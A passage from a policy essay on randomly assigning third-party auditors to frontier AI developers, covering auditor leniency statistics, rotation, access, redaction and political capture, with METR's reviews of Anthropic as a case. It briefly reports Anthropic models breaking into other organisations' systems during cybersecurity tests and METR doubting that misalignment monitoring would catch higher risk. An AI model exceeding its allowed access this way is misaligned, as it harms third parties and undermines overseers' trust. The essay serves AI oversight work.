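If officials solved that problem and agreed on what an adverse finding is, they could try to compare how lenient auditors are, as researchers can for New York's IROs. But they would need far more audits than a handful of developers could supply.

Say one auditor reports an adverse finding in 30% of its audits and another in 50%. Officials want no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The usual formula for the number of audits each auditor must complete is:

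(1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

The 0.4 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the limits on the two kinds of error. So the officials need about 93 audits from each firm.

Auditing five developers twice a year produces ten audits a year. If six firms share them equally, each firm reaches 93 audits after about 56 years. The Massachusetts schedule would double the number of reports, and each firm would then need 28 years. New York closed 9,805 appeals in 2025. If its three IROs had split them evenly, each would have passed 93 appeals in under two weeks.

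Only a very large difference would show up sooner, and even telling a firm with a 10% rate from one with a 90% rate would take about seven audits each, or roughly four years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that audits are independent, when the same five companies would be audited repeatedly, often with the same unresolved problems.

Even if officials can't measure strictness, developers may still be able to shop for lenient auditors, because a developer has much better information than an adverse-finding rate. It sees which questions the auditor asked and which it didn't. It may also know about a problem that the auditor missed, which the official reading the report can't know. A developer might learn more about its auditor from one audit than the government would from ten years of statistics.

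### Stretching the pool

The most practical way to handle the shortage is to draw only a lead auditor, which then hires specialists. Brundage and colleagues expect such subcontracting to be common for some time, because few organisations have all the skills needed. In the invented draw, the biology firm could return as a subcontractor. Former employees of a developer could take narrow technical jobs on a team that someone else leads.

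But if every lead auditor hires the same biology firm, the same people do the biological part of every audit, whichever lead is drawn. A lead could also act as a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work and couldn't have passed the conflict screen. Brundage and colleagues recognise the second danger and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. An official could go further and publish each subcontractor's share of the hours. If there are two qualified specialists, the official could also choose between them by lot.

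Multi-year terms also help. With three-year terms, five developers need five draws every three years, and a firm that knows it has three years of work can afford to train people. But a long term also keeps a scarce team from taking other work. Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that a multi-month audit might cost $1 million or more. Even several times that is small beside the $10 billion in spending that defines a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

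Re-auditing a sample would restore some of the lost checking. When two firms examine the same company, officials can compare them on the same facts without waiting for hundreds of different audits. If a report contained 20 tests that a second firm could repeat, five re-audits would give 100 comparisons. These would provide less evidence than 100 separate audits, because tests at one company tend to fail together. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that frontier models vary from run to run, so a second firm would have to repeat a test several times before blaming the first. Judgements about whether a risk is acceptable are even harder to compare.

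Each re-audit also needs another team without conflicts of interest, and such teams are scarce. Checking two of the ten audits each year would raise the workload by up to a fifth. That still seems a better use of auditors than auditing every developer more often, because without re-audits officials have almost no way to discover a lenient auditor.

Government could fill some of the gap. Irwin reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are writing a bill that would have government evaluators do part of the work until enough IVOs exist. Britain's institute is evidence that a government can assemble a large technical team, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts on public salaries. Hiring people away from organizations such as METR also wouldn't increase the total number of evaluators. Government could instead pay private auditors,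 which would remove one conflict of interest without requiring the state to run the audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose increasing the number of auditors by training academics, including graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who have many of the needed skills and could use the income. California has passed laws that set standards for IVOs and create a registry of evaluators. The laws don't add auditors, but the registry could show how many there are.

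### Rotating firms in a field where people know each other

A small pool also makes it harder to decide how long an auditor should stay. Suppose a new auditor needs four months to learn how a developer works. That is a third of a one-year term, a ninth of a three-year term and an eighteenth of a six-year term, so extending the term from one year to three saves a much larger share of the time than extending it from three to six. Good records would shorten those four months. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for another firm to repeat the work, and a successor could start from the same files.

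That saving comes with the risk that auditors grow fond of the people they audit. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (Krywko quotes both). Koivula and Tlaie's fund would rotate assessors, and they note that Britain already requires rotation for the auditors of listed companies. They also worry about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed, which rotation alone wouldn't prevent.

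A term of about three years looks reasonable on those numbers. But rotation may help less here than it did in Italy, where the draw helped most when the new auditor lived at least an hour away. Many specialists in frontier AI already know the people they would be auditing, so a replacement firm may also have friends at the developer. Accenture or Booz Allen might have fewer such ties, but probably also less of the specialist knowledge that made METR the obvious choice. A mixed team could combine some distance with some expertise, with an outsider leading the audit and signing the report, and specialists doing the technical work for no more than one term at a time.

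## What developers, officials and auditors can still influence after assignment

METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 is a good test of how much a fair draw from a big enough pool would change, because a lottery among today's evaluators could easily have produced the same pairing.

In August, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted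 that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That is a tough review from an auditor the company had agreed to work with. It may have helped that METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. Its feedback changed some wording and part of the methodology but none of the conclusions.

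If METR had been assigned by a draw, Anthropic would not have chosen the reviewer or had a say in whether METR came back. The veto and the redaction right would have remained, and METR would still have had only one document to work from.

A veto that appears unused is also hard to interpret, because a review that a company blocks may leave no public trace. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, four of them adverse, and developers veto two of the adverse ones. The public then sees eight reviews, of which 25% are adverse, although the true share was 40%.

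### The developer's own yardstick

Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework that the developer wrote. Say a framework promises tests before any public release, and the developer lets its staff use an untested model for four months. The strictest auditor in the pool would have to report that the company kept its promise. (An insurer that writes a cut-off into its policy ties the reviewer's hands in much the same way.)

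A narrow framework could cancel the whole benefit of random assignment. With the five auditors from the earlier examples, random assignment raised expected strictness from 0.20 to 0.40. If the framework covers only half of the developer's real problems, the auditor can report only those, and the chance of catching a given problem falls back to 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar accusation by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility.

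Thresholds need to be flexible because they can go out of date within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An update can loosen a good threshold, but it can just as easily correct a bad one.

Still, the threshold can decide the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An auditor asked only whether catastrophic risk was low would have passed the company, but one asked whether the models had crossed the threshold might not have.

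The upper tier of the FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring an assessment of whether the framework is adequate. For the lower tier, a law could hold the developer to the framework in force when the audit period began and require the auditor to report every later change.

Nobody has a good outside standard to replace it yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than work through a checklist. That seems right for now, but it leaves more to the investigators' judgement, so it matters more who picks them.

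### Access and time

METR's dealings with developers show how much the terms can vary even when the auditor stays the same:

| Engagement | What METR saw | What a company could do to the report | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and other non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave before approving its release | Some supporting details |
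| Review of Anthropic, 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic, 5 November | The private risk report, internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

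Reviewers had more access in November than in October, which is encouraging, but access had fallen before that. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared other material as well as drafts of its report. A year later, the October reviewers had only the report. This matters even if nobody intended it as pressure because, as Fathom points out, the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. A developer that sets the access therefore also determines much of the audit.

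Variation like this is the best argument for a standard contract. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed standard terms called AEF-1.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms as a guard against auditor shopping, but assignment would not remove the need for them. A developer that can't choose its auditor could still negotiate with whichever one it draws, offering a lenient firm three months and every log it asks for, and a strict firm two weeks and a summary. To prevent this, the law would have to fix the terms before the draw. METR's experience suggests that the most important terms are no veto, no early exit, a short list of permitted reasons for redaction, and a right for the auditor to say what it asked for and didn't get.

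The contract should also set when the audit period begins. If an audit lasts ten weeks and the developer takes five to set up the auditor's accounts, the auditor loses half its time even though the developer never refused access. Counting the ten weeks from the day the accounts work would remove this incentive to delay.

Even an auditor with the right to see everything depends on somebody knowing what records exist. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that the company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search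 to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

By Anthropic's own account, this was an honest mistake, and it came to light because an outsider was due to receive the files. So even a routine request for documents can be useful. But if the auditor had accepted the first collection, its report would have covered only three incidents, however careful it was. A law could require the developer to give the auditor an inventory of its records, signed by an executive, and to let the auditor run some searches itself.

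Readers of an audit report also need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think the top two aren't feasible yet. An official label stating the audit's level would stop a developer from advertising a light review as a thorough one, no matter who picked the auditor.

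### Redaction

Anthropic had its strongest formal power over the October review but removed nothing from it, whereas it removed most of the key evidence from the November review. This may be partly because the November team had seen far more that Anthropic had reason to withhold. If so, the public will tend to see less of the evidence behind the conclusions of deeper audits.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a serious reason, particularly for people who want AI development to slow down. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

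However, a company can also leave out information that would teach its rivals very little. Brinsa compares two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up the work significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Readers would have learned from that sentence how close the call was, and it's hard to see how a competitor could build anything with it.

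An assignment rule doesn't directly address developers' edits to audit reports. It may even make readers too trusting, because they know the developer didn't pick the auditor and may forget that it edited the report. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it much harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly ones. Scientists could use the same evidence to identify a careless auditor chosen by lottery.

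The FRONTIER Act would at least give one outsider, the government, the unredacted report. A stronger rule would make the developer choose a reason for each redaction from a fixed list, with options such as security or trade secrets, and let an official with access to the full text reject that reason. In November, METR was already allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Every assigned auditor should have that right, because it helps readers to know when an auditor can't disclose the reasons for a conclusion.

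Developers can give auditors better terms without a law requiring it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic agreed to these terms voluntarily, so it can leave them out of the next agreement.

### Release dates

METR's two reviews of the August report covered models Anthropic had in mid-July, and they came out about 14 and 16 weeks later. In between, METR published the results of a pre-release test of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Someone reading the reviews in November was therefore learning about the risks of a previous generation of models.

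A developer could exploit that delay. If the audit period ends on 30 June, the developer could release a risky model on 2 July, and the next report would be half a year away. Brundage and colleagues would combine regular audits with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and would have findings lapse once the facts they relied on change. The last rule would prevent the developer from still citing June's clean report in September.

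Companies use powerful models internally before releasing them, so tying every audit to a public release would be a mistake. For this reason, METR designed its pilot to examine whole companies at regular intervals.

Assignment creates one timing problem of its own. If the official announces six weeks ahead that the strictest auditor in the pool will take over, the developer can use that time to rush out releases that its current, more lenient auditor is likely to pass. Drawing the new auditor closer to the handover shortens that window, and letting the new auditor review the previous six months of releases would remove most of the benefit of rushing.

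### Objections and job offers

A developer that chooses its own auditor has no need to object to one. Once an official assigns auditors, objecting becomes the developer's most direct way to remove a strict auditor, so assignment makes influence through objections a bigger problem.

The objection could be plausible. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If a draw had selected METR, a developer could have cited those incidents and asked for another auditor, and an official with little technical help might have agreed out of caution.

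Suppose a developer always objects to the two strictest of the five auditors, at 0.5 and 0.6, and the official accepts half of those objections and redraws from the other four. The developer can then expect:

(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4375 + 0.475) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.36

That removes about a fifth of the draw's gain. This is less damaging than an unexplained rejection like the one in Oregon's statute, which brought the figure down to 0.325, but still a large loss when the objections may be baseless. Besides checking auditors' security at the licensing stage, the official could publish rejected objections, because a company that objected to every strict auditor would soon embarrass itself.

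Job offers also become more valuable as a way to influence auditors. A developer can no longer offer its auditor the next audit, but it can offer the lead auditor a well-paid job once the term ends. An auditor who would like to work at the company in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, even if nobody mentions the report.

The usual answer is a cooling-off period, during which a person can't move between an auditor and a developer. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions, because a developer's former employee may otherwise judge a safeguard that they or their friends built. Restricting auditors' moves to developers would also limit a developer's ability to weaken a strict firm by hiring its best testers. Losing three of them could weaken a firm of 20 people, even if all three had been honest auditors.

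It is hard to decide how long the cooling-off period should last in such a small field. Banning every auditor from working for any of the five developers for two years might deter many of the people the pool needs most. A narrower rule could apply only to those who led an audit or signed its report, and bar them only from the developer they audited, with some pay while they wait. Junior staff would have to disclose any job offer from a developer and stop working on that developer's audit. A developer could still recruit from a rival's auditor, but that seems less dangerous than having too few auditors.

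The same period should apply to firms. Otherwise a developer could promise an assigned auditor two years of consulting as soon as its term ended, and the ban on other work during the term would only delay the reward.

### The official who keeps the list

Even if the lottery is completely fair, an official can influence an audit by changing the list of auditors. Removing the strictest of the five lowers average strictness from 0.40 to 0.35.

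A general list of auditors offers some protection against favoritism, because a change to it affects every developer. An official who removed the strictest auditor to help a friendly company would also help that company's competitors. Decisions about a single developer are a greater danger. The official decides whether a conflict of interest disqualifies an auditor, and may also decide what expertise a particular audit needs.

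For instance, an official could set a sensible-sounding requirement of "at least ten weeks' experience inside a frontier developer". At the end of 2026, METR would meet it and perhaps very few others would, so the official would have chosen METR while appearing to set a standard. Another requirement could just as easily exclude METR.

Politics could also influence what happens after a report. For example, an auditor might fault a company close to the administration, and a month later the official might begin proceedings to revoke the auditor's licence. One ground for revocation in the FRONTIER Act is that new technology has made an IVO's methods obsolete, and an official could say that of almost any IVO in this field.

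A published draw prevents the official from faking the result or secretly drawing again after seeing an unwelcome name, but it can't protect an auditor who was never on the list.

Fixing the criteria in advance stops the official from changing the qualifications once the likely winner is known. It does less to prevent the official from writing them for one firm from the start. Public comment would help with that, especially if the official also had to publish how many firms each requirement would exclude. A requirement that leaves only one of six firms eligible should need a very good explanation.

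Courts can make the official give reasons and produce the evidence behind them, which would probably stop the crudest political removals. They are less help in a dispute over whether an auditor's methods are out of date, because a judge may hesitate to overrule a technical agency. Courts are also slow. If a case takes a year, another auditor will have written two six-monthly reports before the first one gets its licence back. A law could let the auditor keep its current audits until a court has ruled, unless the official shows an urgent security problem.

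Brundage and colleagues would put an "auditor of auditors" between the government and the audit firms, a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Someone would still have to appoint the nonprofit's board, but it would be harder for an official to remove an auditor suddenly for political reasons, because the official would have to go through a body with its own staff and records.

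Assignment gives the government more influence than a licensed market does, where an official can revoke a firm's license but can't send the firm to a particular company. People who fear political interference more than auditor shopping could reasonably prefer the market. The protections above narrow the difference, but none of them would do much against an administration that controlled the licensing office and was willing to lose in court a year later.

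### What auditors still want

An auditor can try to get more assignments by entering the draw under several names, as IROs could if states let them. Texas's ban on common ownership of IROs would be easy to apply to AI auditors, but it would also have to cover firms that share directors or senior staff, because nonprofits have no owners.

Assignment would weaken auditors' incentive to reach friendly findings, but wouldn't remove it. With a draw and a legal right of access, an evaluator such as METR would no longer need a developer's permission for its next assessment, but it would still rely on free model access for its own research. After a harsh audit, a developer could cut that access or answer the evaluator's emails more slowly, and give a rival evaluator early use of its next model.

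A common fund could buy this access for every licensed auditor at the normal price. Where a developer gives some evaluators early access for research, the law could require it to offer the same access to all licensed auditors. This requirement is more important than the fund, which couldn't buy access to models that aren't on sale.

Funding may be less of a problem for some auditors than it was. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors may not be willing to support six organisations on that scale, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. Official rates would let an auditor earn a living without having to please a donor or a developer.

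An auditor that gets all its work through a government list depends on the official who runs the list instead of on the developer. It therefore has a reason to write what that official wants to read, whether that is a clean report on a national champion or a damaging one on a company out of favour. Long fixed terms help, and so does separating the power to license auditors from the power to approve their fees. Random re-audits would help more, provided that the official doesn't choose which reports to re-audit, because a second team might then catch an auditor that had slanted its findings in either direction.
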